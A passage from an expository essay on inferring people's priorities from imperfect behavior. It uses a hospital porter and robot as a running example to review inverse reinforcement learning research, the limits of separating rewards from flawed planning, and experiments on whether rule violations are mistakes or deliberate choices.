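Next, the robot names the neglected feature and asks the person for demonstrations that focus on it. If the distance to the laptop matters to the person, it should now clearly affect how they move the cup.

Finally, the program fits a single set of weights to all the demonstrations, but with different values of β. For the original demonstrations, it assigns a low β to the neglected feature and a high β to the others. For the new ones, it does the reverse. If every feature had the same β in all the demonstrations, the original ones would count as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. If the person paid less attention to the cup while concentrating on the laptop, the new ones would also count as evidence that keeping the cup upright doesn't matter.

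### What the robot study tested

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four goals: keeping the cup upright, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop and a person. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these goals, followed by up to five more that focused on whichever goals the robot named. The method recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen goals, both when the demonstrator had ignored one goal and when it had ignored two, although with two the size of the advantage depended on which goals they were.

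The simulated demonstrators followed the same formula as the learner, with a separate β for each feature, so the simulation couldn't show whether the formula fits people.

Merker and colleagues then recruited twelve people to guide a real robot arm under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed how it would currently move the mug. In the third, it named the goal it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition, for a total of 216.

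Merker and colleagues combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much better or worse the learned reward became, on a scale normalized by the range of true rewards. It improved by 0.021 when the robot named the goal, but got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked and by 0.016 when the robot showed its planned movement.

Most of this difference seems to come from the reweighting, which the main comparison applied only when the robot had named the goal. When Merker and colleagues removed the reweighting from that condition, the reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other two. When they applied the reweighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

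Naming the goal still gives the robot a reason to assume that the person attended to it. In the condition where the robot showed its planned movement, participants often misjudged which goal it had misunderstood, so the robot would have been reweighting their demonstrations based on a guess.

The demonstrations also changed when the robot named a goal. Participants varied more in how they handled the other goals, which suggests that they paid less attention to those, but they also varied more on the named goal. In the task about keeping away from a person, the standard deviation across participants was 0.022 when the robot only asked and 0.099 when it named the goal.

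Merker and colleagues think the request was ambiguous. In the laptop task, some participants thought they were being asked to show a safe working distance, and others to stay as far away as possible. Such differences are a problem for a method that treats variation as a sign of inattention, especially if it pools demonstrations from several people.

The study also didn't test whether the method can tell indifference from inattention. The experimenters told participants about all four goals and reminded them before each condition, so everyone had a reason to care about all of them. The robot always named the right goal, because the experimenters had chosen it in advance. In the simulations, the only features the demonstrators didn't care about were distractors, such as a fork and an apple, and the language model was meant to remove those before the robot asked anything. Merker and colleagues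 suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters to the person, and request demonstrations only if it does.

Such a question would help with the porter too, because variation alone would reveal little about his priorities. On clear mornings he breaches neither norm, so neither breach varies. The method would probably infer that he attends closely to both, and would generate no question for him. Even if that is right, it doesn't show which norm he would breach when a slow patient fills the corridor.

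### Learning when nobody gets it right

The earlier methods in this section require a formula for how errors occur, but another approach requires only a limit on how bad they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that someone has declared how far each demonstrator's behavior can fall short of the best. The learner then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within his limit.

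Allowing for error loosens the inequalities that the porter's choices provide. If he never errs, his accepting a 5-minute delay on Monday and pushing on Thursday to avoid a 20-minute one put the ratio w_A/w_B between 5 and 20. Suppose instead that each choice may be worse than the alternative by up to 0.5, with the weights summing to one. His choice on Monday then implies only that 5w_B − w_A ≤ 0.5, and his choice on Thursday only that w_A − 20w_B ≤ 0.5, so the ratio can be anywhere between 3 and 41.

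A second porter with the same limit can narrow this range. If she accepts a 10-minute delay instead of pushing past, the ratio must be at least 6.3. Neither porter has to be perfect, and the learner doesn't need to know why they err, because errors from blind corners, slow clocks and daydreams all count toward the same limit.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator does things that nobody in the record has done and his declared limit on how far he falls short of the best behavior is small enough. They also prove that the learner can come close to the right set even if no demonstrator comes close to the best behavior. This requires the demonstrators together to rule out every seriously wrong reward, and their declared limits to be close to their actual shortfalls.

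By contrast, they construct cases in which a Boltzmann-type method with a separate β for each demonstrator has a constant error, while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small. Methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators can fail in the same way. Boltzmann-type methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often. If every porter in a hospital takes a longer route past the café, such a method will assign a high reward to passing the café, even if the habit serves no purpose.

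The limits are hard to choose because a porter's shortfall depends on the true weights, which the hospital is trying to learn. Suppose his true ratio is 10 and he carelessly pushes past a patient to save 4 minutes. With weights that sum to one, this is worse than waiting by about 0.55. If the hospital had declared a limit of 0.5, the learner would conclude that the ratio is at most 9, which excludes the true value. With a limit of 0.6, it would conclude that the ratio is at most 11.5. A much larger limit would also keep the true value but would rule out very little. The hospital might do best to try several limits and check whether the robot's decisions change.

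### The price of a wrong model

A wrong assumption about a demonstrator's errors can hinder reward inference more than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always used a Boltzmann model with β = 10. Some kinds of irrationality made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier, but these differences were small compared with the loss from assuming the wrong kind.

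In one example, an agent can see only four steps ahead, so it goes to a nearby reward and misses a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. Similarly, a porter who thinks only about the next few minutes may take a shortcut into a crowded ward and then have to push past someone, and the learner would conclude that he doesn't much mind pushing.

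No model of people will be exactly right, and even a nearly right one is not always good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved this by constructing demonstrators whose behavior differs only slightly from the assumed model but leads the learner to a reward very far from the true one. However, their construction alters the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the record, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

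Hong and colleagues proved that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. The condition roughly means that making an option better never turns people against it. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their tests with simulated biases and with people playing a computer game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

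This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve the Boltzmann model step by step. But Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify the reward, so their guarantee doesn't cover a porter whose record contains no conflicts.

Designers who keep the Boltzmann model have some evidence that, overall, a slight underestimate of β does less harm than an overestimate. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained a program on simulated demonstrators in small grids, using correct and incorrect values of β, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than he was.

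A likely reason is that a high β makes the learner treat every slip as strong evidence of the demonstrator's priorities. If pushing past is 2 units worse than waiting, a push is about 0.37 times as likely as a wait when β is 0.5, but only about 0.00005 times as likely when β is 5. A learner that assumes the higher value will change its weights drastically to explain a single push.

A designer can also vary β from one observation to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for training language models on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. The usual method sets one β for all comparisons. The proposal lowers it for judgments likely to be biased, so that they influence the learned reward less. A hospital could do the same for choices the porter makes at the end of a long shift. But someone has to know which choices to distrust. If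 the corridor clock has always run slow, every choice has the same bias, and reducing every choice's influence equally won't remove it.

### Testing the model of errors

Rawat and Rust show why fitting the porter's record best isn't enough reason to choose a model of errors. A learner can always set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the record perfectly and makes the person's behavior optimal under the Boltzmann model, whatever the person actually wants. The designers can detect a false reward only when the environment changes and the person does something it didn't predict. They should therefore test a model of errors on situations that the learner hasn't seen.

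Another way to test it is to observe people whose goals are not in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Since the reward was known, the researchers could instead infer what the players believed about their chances of winning with each direction of serve.

The hospital could set up a similar exercise with an actor and a dummy sample. It would tell the porter how many points he loses for each push and each minute of lateness, and record how often and in what way he falls short of the best score. The robot could use these errors to interpret his ordinary record. However, this assumes that he errs in the same way when following the hospital's priorities in an exercise as when following his own in the corridor.

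## Can behavior alone separate priorities from flawed planning?

The hospital has to assume that the porter errs in the same way in an exercise as in the corridor, because his ordinary record can't show whether he does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that any method of inferring priorities from behavior needs some assumption of this kind. Without one, even a learner that knew what the porter would do in every possible situation could not work out what he cares about.

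### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and habits. The behavior π is a complete list of what the person does in each situation, and a planner and reward fit it if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows π and the environment perfectly, so it would learn nothing from watching longer.

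Suppose the porter always gives way to patients, no matter how late the sample is. He may plan well and mind pushing patients aside far more than being late. He may want to push patients aside, but plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he may give way out of a fixed habit unrelated to his priorities.

Any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behavior, π. Every such pair fits the behavior, so the behavior alone cannot rule out any reward.

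Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help separate priorities from flawed planning. It did help Amin and Singh, but their agent made no errors. The list π can already cover every ward, shift and deadline in the hospital, and a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce it however long it is.

The possible harm is large. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the robot does, some reward that fits the behavior would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, suppose the robot must either push one patient or be one minute late, and the weights on the two norms are non-negative and sum to one. The robot loses 1 if it pushes the patient when only the norm against pushing matters, or if it is late when only punctuality matters. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 0.5, and no policy can guarantee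 less.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true split

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore gave the learner a preference for simple explanations. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

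Their argument starts from the fact that no pair can be much simpler than the behavior it explains. Adding one short instruction, "apply p to R", to a program for p and R gives a program for π. So any pair that can be built from π with only a few extra instructions must be nearly as simple as the simplest pair.

They then build three such pairs. In the first, the planner always produces π and the reward is zero everywhere, so the porter cares about nothing. In the second, he gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. He then cares only about doing exactly what he does, much as in the perfectly fitting reward that Rawat and Rust warn against. The third pair reverses the second, so he gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the action with the lowest immediate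 reward.

The true pair is probably longer, because it has to describe his biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call the claim about length a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, including that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating preferences from irrationality despite a very long search. If the conjecture is right, a learner that favors simple explanations will rank the useless pairs above the true one.

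Even if the conjecture is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to tell whether a porter wants to protect patients or see them pushed. If we reverse the true reward and also have the true planner reverse any reward it receives before using it, the two reversals cancel. The behavior is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true planner-reward pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold for languages in which the few operations they use are short, as they are in most standard languages. They also considered penalizing slow programs and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither removes the problem. A learner could meet the equal-complexity requirement by using one useless pair in some situations and another in the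 rest.

### What a list of norms rules out

The hospital robot has a narrower problem, because it already has norms A and B and the weights on them can't be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss cases where the list of norms is already given, so what follows is an inference from their theorem, not a published finding.

The list rules out the perverse reading with reversed weights, because reversing 10 and 1 gives −10 and −1, which the robot doesn't allow. But a perverse porter could still have positive weights. If he cared mostly about punctuality and always chose the worst option by his own standards, he too would give way in a conflict. On clear mornings, though, he would dawdle or push people for no reason. The porter's behavior on clear mornings can't reveal how he ranks A and B, but it does show that he isn't perverse in general.

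Habit remains a possible explanation, because a planner that ignores the weights produces the same behavior whatever they are. Suppose the porter would accept only two minutes of lateness to avoid a push, but gives way automatically. A robot that assumes his behavior reflects his priorities will hold up a sample for an hour to avoid one push, thirty times the delay he would accept. Seeing him push past once to avoid a 20-minute delay would show that he doesn't always give way, but it wouldn't rule out a more detailed habit, such as a rule he picked up from a colleague to push past when the delay would exceed 15 minutes.

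Behavior alone also can't separate a high priority on one norm from a bias toward it. Suppose the porter waits whenever the delay is under 15 minutes and pushes past whenever it is longer. He may consider a push as bad as 15 minutes of lateness, or as bad as 10 minutes but exaggerate its danger by half, or as bad as 5 minutes but exaggerate its danger threefold. His behavior reveals only the ratio of his weights multiplied by his exaggeration, so any positive ratio can fit his behavior if he exaggerates by the right amount. As with differences in attention, watching him in other corridors doesn't separate his weights from his exaggeration.

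The exaggeration might come from a false belief about how often pushed patients fall. Behavior doesn't fully reveal beliefs either, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows for an agent's model of the world.

The list rules out the most alarming explanation of the porter's behavior, but it doesn't narrow the ratio between A and B at all. To narrow it, the robot needs an assumption about how the porter plans.

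### Answers are behavior too

The theorem still applies if the learner asks the porter about a constructed dilemma, because giving an answer is also an action. Some process turns his priorities into the words "I would wait", and the learner has to assume something about that process. He may be reporting his priorities accurately, trying to sound kind, or picking the first option every time. Any set of answers is consistent with any weights, given a suitable answering process.

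The methods that ask questions all assume a model of how people's priorities affect their responses. MORAL interprets its expert's answers with a Boltzmann model. Merker and colleagues chose the rationality parameters for the demonstrations their robot requests by testing values on simulated human feedback. If real people respond to requests differently, researchers can't tell from the responses alone.

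The hospital could ask the porter whether the push was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this settles the matter, because people's judgments of rationality are unstable. The porter's answer may depend on who asks him and when. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. Other studies found that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

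Asking the porter questions can still help. A slow clock distorts his actions but not his answers about a stated delay, while a wish to sound kind may distort only his answers. A learner can use this difference if it assumes that the two distortions are unrelated.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that learners need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot establish. One example is "a push that he apologizes for at once was probably an accident". They compare this need to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

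People can judge each other's motives, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. One candidate is the assumption that others are roughly rational. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a 2009 proposal that people understand others by inverse planning, which means asking what goals would make an action sensible.

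A good normative assumption can greatly help a robot tell a porter's priorities from his mistakes. If the hospital assumes that a porter never means to push someone he hasn't seen, the robot can disregard every push at the blind corner. But it is hard to choose whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. A nurse might call the porter's 15-minute wait considerate, while a laboratory manager might call it timid, and the robot would learn different weights from each.

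### Learning biases where the goal is known

A learner can study how people err when their goal is known, as in the hospital's exercise, instead of assuming how they err. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward.

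Of the twelve kinds of demonstrator, one planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as seeing only nearby rewards or overestimating the chance that a move would succeed. The other six were noisy versions of these. For each kind, a neural network first learned the demonstrator's planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. It then kept the planner fixed and inferred the unknown rewards behind 1,000 more demonstrations.

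Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Instead of known rewards, this version relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

They measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward. The table shows averages over all twelve kinds of demonstrator.

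| What the network assumed or learned | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 67% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann planner | 80% |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 90% |
| Learned both together, starting from a perfect planner | 85% to 86% |
| Learned both together, with no such starting point | about 0% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrators were competent, the network predicted their actions well but learned nothing useful about their rewards.

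Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximated planning. For the demonstrator who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the reward and the network 87%. The exact program made no allowance for biases, yet it beat the network for all six noise-free demonstrators, but it recovered less than 9% with some of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for now, agents need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases.

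A bias can help a learner infer rewards if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person always moves away from a hole, whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't show which one is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Suppose the porter loses 10 points for each push and 1 for each minute of lateness in the hospital's exercise. He should wait up to 10 minutes to avoid a push, but he waits up to 15, so he seems to exaggerate how bad a push is by half. If he also waits up to 15 minutes in the real corridor, the robot can divide 15 by 1.5 and conclude that he considers a push as bad as 10 minutes of lateness.

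This calculation works only if the porter plans the same way in both places. Shah and colleagues also make this assumption and call it very strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. His planning may also change as he gains experience. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that learn people's shortcomings assume that the way people act stays fixed.

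The calculation also assumes that he adopts the hospital's points as his goal. If he dislikes pushing anyone, even an actor, the extra five minutes reflect his own priorities, and dividing by 1.5 removes what the robot is meant to learn.

### Which wrong models do no harm

A learner may not need an exact model of how the demonstrator plans if the model's errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless. They call a model robust to a given error if the learner is still certain to infer a reward that has the same best courses of action as the true one.

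The Boltzmann model passes this test whenever the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other and sometimes takes each of the others. The frequency of each mistake doesn't have to match the model's formula. A model that assumes the demonstrator makes no errors fails if he makes any.

This guarantee is weaker than the robot needs. Suppose the porter considers a push as bad as 10 minutes of lateness, and he waits through a 4-minute delay on 70 days out of 100. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 and a weight of 1 per minute correctly infers that waiting is best, but it estimates that a push is only as bad as 4.8 minutes of lateness. The robot would therefore push past when the delay is 8 minutes, even though the porter's priorities favor waiting. Skalse and Abate confirm that none of the standard models guarantees the right behavior once the environment changes. If the learner must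 also rank all the worse courses of action correctly, its Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β.

A habit or a strong bias violates the condition. If the porter overestimates pushes by half, he usually waits when the delay is 12 minutes, although pushing past would be better by his own priorities. The hospital can't detect this from his record without knowing which action was best.

A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines how large the errors can get. Skalse and Abate object to the squared error that Hong and colleagues used, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all courses of action alike. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the demonstrator discounts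 the future, or about what the demonstrator's actions lead to, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, so the inferred reward may be almost unrelated to the true one.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, many of which the robot's list of norms excludes. Suppose the penalty for a push applies immediately, the penalty for lateness applies ten steps later when the sample arrives, and the porter switches from waiting to pushing at 10 minutes of lateness. With a discount factor of 0.99, a push is as bad as 9.0 minutes of lateness. With 0.98, it is as bad as 8.2 minutes, so a small mistake about the discount factor causes only a small error in the weights. With 0.9, it is as bad as 3.5 minutes, which would change many of the robot's decisions.

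Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is among those that remain. For the robot, this means the list must include everything the porter cares about. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they write that eliminating all error from models of the demonstrator will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. Few real domains may be narrower than a hospital corridor with two norms.

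### Checking the assumptions

In practice, much depends on whether the hospital can check its assumptions about the porter without relying on the choices it wants to interpret.

One way to separate priorities from flawed planning is to look at the process behind a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the labels in the code accurately describe its parts, and a human brain has no such labels.

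The hospital can still observe parts of the porter's process from outside, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Independent check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| He saw the patient | Record where he was looking | Whether he took in what he saw |
| He knew how late the sample was | Compare the corridor clock with the correct time | Whether he looked at the clock |
| He judges the risk of a fall correctly | Compare his estimate with the accident records | Whether he acts on that estimate |
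| He isn't following a fixed habit | Change the points in the exercise and see whether he adapts | Whether he is as flexible in the real corridor |
| His extra caution is a mistake | None | Who should decide |

Changing the points can also help explain why the porter waits an extra five minutes. If the penalty for a push rises from 10 points to 20, a porter who exaggerates the penalty by half will wait up to 30 minutes, while one who adds 5 points for his own dislike of pushing will wait up to 25.

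The last row needs a normative assumption. Suppose the porter once saw a patient fall, and now believes that pushes cause falls far more often than the accident records show. If the hospital tells him the real figure and he then waits in the corridor for only 10 minutes instead of 15, the extra five came from a false belief, and few people would want the robot to copy that delay. If he accepts the figure and still waits for 15, his caution may be a lasting effect of the accident or a considered view about how to treat patients, and the hospital has to decide whether its robot should wait as long.

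## Are violations mostly choices or mistakes?

The hospital could tell the porter how rarely patients fall while being pushed and see whether he then waits less. Economists have run a similar test on hundreds of people. They show each person that he has broken a rule he wanted to follow, then let him change the choice, drop the rule or keep both.

### Asking the violator

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding the rule and what the choice implied. Their definition doesn't specify the cause, so it covers both errors and noise.

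They tested six rules of rational choice. One is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers lottery A to B and B to C should also choose A over C. Another is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is removed.

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided whether to let each rule determine a later choice or make it themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay. To catch people who would agree to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after preferring A to B and B to C. Participants accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

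They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked these choices because people in earlier studies broke the rules on them. Wanting to follow a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, a screen showed participants each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. In 47% of the 468 violations, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. In 13% they dropped the rule, in 37% they left both as they were, and the other 3% were mixtures. So when participants resolved the inconsistency, they treated the choice as the mistake about four times out of five. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had also been the hardest to make.

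Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many people left the inconsistency unresolved because they were tired. In a version that charged participants $1 for making the choices themselves, more people accepted the rules and so faced more revisions. Participants in that version left 33% of violations unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

### From lotteries to norms

These are rules of consistency, not moral norms. Intransitive lottery choices hurt nobody else, and nobody scolds a person for making them, so the rules lack the demand from others that Malle and colleagues treat as part of a norm. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often porters push patients by mistake.

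The gap between accepting a rule and keeping it is more likely to carry over. A porter who believes in giving way may not do so when he is in a hurry, so a robot can't infer from his pushing past that he doesn't believe in it.

The method can be used for norms too, but the answers mean something different. Suppose the hospital shows the porter footage of the push and reminds him of norm A. He might say that he should have waited, that he doesn't accept A, or that he accepts A and would push past again. The last answer is puzzling for lotteries, where the rules allow no exceptions, but for norms it describes a trade-off in which A matters and the sample mattered more. The response that Nielsen and Rehbeck found hardest to explain would therefore be the most useful one for learning priorities, unless the porter gives it only because he is tired of being asked.

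### A reanalysis and a replication

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reproduced the original results from the original data, then analysed each rule separately and accounted for the correlation between each person's answers. People revised their choices to fit the real rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, the difference could be due to chance. For one of those four, however, only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite, which left almost nothing to compare.

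Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% accepted the rule, but 51% also accepted its opposite, which suggests that many weren't reading closely. People who had accepted and broken the rule changed an average of 21% of the choices that broke it, compared with 7% for its opposite. In the Ohio laboratory, the figures were about 71% and 17%. People did revise more for the rule than for its opposite, but online they left most violations unchanged.

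When people leave a violation unrevised, it is hard to tell whether it was a mistake or a choice, because the revision rates fit both explanations. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize a violation when the rule involves complicated lotteries, which would make it a mistake. They also suggest that people who break one of these rules, called independence, may simply reject it, which would make the violation a choice. They cite the 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky and two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse, in which violations persisted after participants had read arguments for the rule.

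A revision can also be ambiguous. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule on 500 people online and found that participants changed their lottery choices in 31% of violations, whether they had broken the real rule or its opposite. Among people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking, 36% changed their choices to fit the real rule and 17% dropped it. Above-average scorers were about equally likely to do either. Some participants may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen, or used it to settle a difficult choice. A porter who says "I should have waited" to a manager holding the rulebook may be doing the same.

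### The same method with the opposite result

In the working paper *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in ways that made it easier to reject a rule. They left out the rules' opposites, which may have made the real rules look good by comparison in the original experiment. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. Participants reviewed all their choices about a rule together, including those that had followed it. They also counted all participants, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered revisions only to people who had accepted the rule.

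They also chose lotteries where people might have a reason to pick the worse option. In one pair, a single number from 1 to 100 determines the prize in both lotteries. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second a 38% chance, and otherwise they pay nothing. The first is therefore slightly better, and choosing the second violates a rule called stochastic dominance. But on a fifth of the numbers, the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing that €30 has a reason to choose the second.

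In the main experiment, 237 people each faced four rules. In about a quarter of these 948 cases, the participant broke the rule and then responded in a way that Herweg and colleagues could interpret clearly. They classified nearly 70% of those cases as intentional, because the participant ended up without the rule and with choices that still broke it. They classified the rest as mistakes, because the participant ended up with the rule and with choices that followed it.

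They also classified participants, and found that 52% of those they could classify had intentionally broken at least one rule. But they could classify fewer than half of the 237 participants, so these intentional violators made up about 23% of the total.

The table compares the two experiments on the four rules they share. It shows the percentage of violations that were mistakes, leaving out those that participants didn't clearly resolve. The units differ slightly, since the Ohio figures count single violations and the Bonn figures count each person's overall response to a rule.

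| Rule | Ohio, 2022 | Bonn, everyone | Bonn, only people who had accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance (take the lottery with better odds) | 58% | 55% | 87% |
| Transitivity | 93% | 27% | 57% |
| Consistency (same odds, same choice) | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| Branch independence (ignore what both lotteries share) | 100% | 9% | 38% |

Counting only people who had accepted the rule raises the share of mistakes by about 30 percentage points, so part of the disagreement is about whose violations to count. A large gap remains for the last three rules, although the Ohio figure for branch independence comes from only 22 violations. The lotteries' on-screen format probably doesn't explain the gap, because another 112 people saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format and most of their clear violations were still intentional. The wording, the missing opposites, the joint review and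 the choice of lotteries all changed at once, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

Herweg and colleagues also treat inaction unevenly. They count a person who broke a rule and then changed nothing as an intentional violator if he had declined the rule, but as unclear if he had accepted it. They count a violation as a mistake only if the person changes a choice, so tired participants who change nothing can add to the intentional violations but not to the mistakes. Herweg and colleagues reply that the participant changed his mind about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. But in the other 70% or so of the intentional cases, the participant had declined the rule from the start, which may mean only that he wanted to choose for himself. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little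 by handing over the choice.

A hospital that adopts this method should therefore require an answer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online version, participants had to say whether they still wanted the rule and whether they still wanted their original choices. Even so, they left 40% of violations inconsistent, so default settings can't explain all of the unresolved cases.

### Errors and violations on the road

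Traffic researchers study rules that protect other people, so their evidence is closer to the porter's case. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) introduced the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks drivers how often they do things they shouldn't. They gave it to 520 drivers and looked for behaviors that the same drivers tended to report.

The answers formed three groups: deliberate violations, such as speeding; dangerous errors, such as failing to see a pedestrian when turning; and mostly harmless lapses, such as switching on the wrong control. Older drivers reported fewer violations than younger ones but about as many errors. Men reported more violations than women but fewer lapses. Reason and colleagues concluded that violations have social and motivational causes, while errors come from the way people process information.

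If the same is true of porters, a robot shouldn't fit a single error rate to everything a porter does wrong. A porter who often pushes past patients on purpose may not often fail to see them. The remedies differ too, since better lighting at the blind corner would reduce the errors but not the violations.

The questionnaire can't show whether most breaches on the road are deliberate. Its totals depend on which behaviors the researchers listed, and drivers rate how often they do each one on a rough scale instead of counting. Drivers also can't report errors they didn't notice, such as missing a stop sign they never saw, and they may leave out violations they are embarrassed to admit. Reason and colleagues acknowledged the problem of self-reporting when they wrote that women were more prone to lapses, or more honest about them.

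De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, combined studies that had measured driving speed as well as self-reported violations and errors. Drivers who reported more violations tended to drive faster, with a correlation of about 0.24, while reported errors showed no such link. This supports the distinction between violations and errors, but the correlation is too weak to tell whether a particular driver sped on purpose.

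### How observers read a breach

As an observer, the robot in the corridor has to consider that there may have been no norm to break, which the violator usually doesn't have to consider. Tan and Ong found that a breach makes people less confident that the norm exists.

How much a breach should lower that confidence depends on how often people break the norm by mistake. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the hospital has norm A. It expects porters to push past a slow patient 5% of the time if A exists and 50% if it doesn't. One push then lowers its confidence to about 47%. But at a blind corner, even porters who accept A might push someone 40% of the time. If the robot takes that into account, the same push lowers its confidence only to about 88%.

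Oldenburg and Tan's learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms with certainty and plans to comply with them, so it can't explain a breach by supposing that the agent hadn't heard of the norm. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this assumption may be inaccurate, since the others may also be unsure of the norms, but it means the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes.

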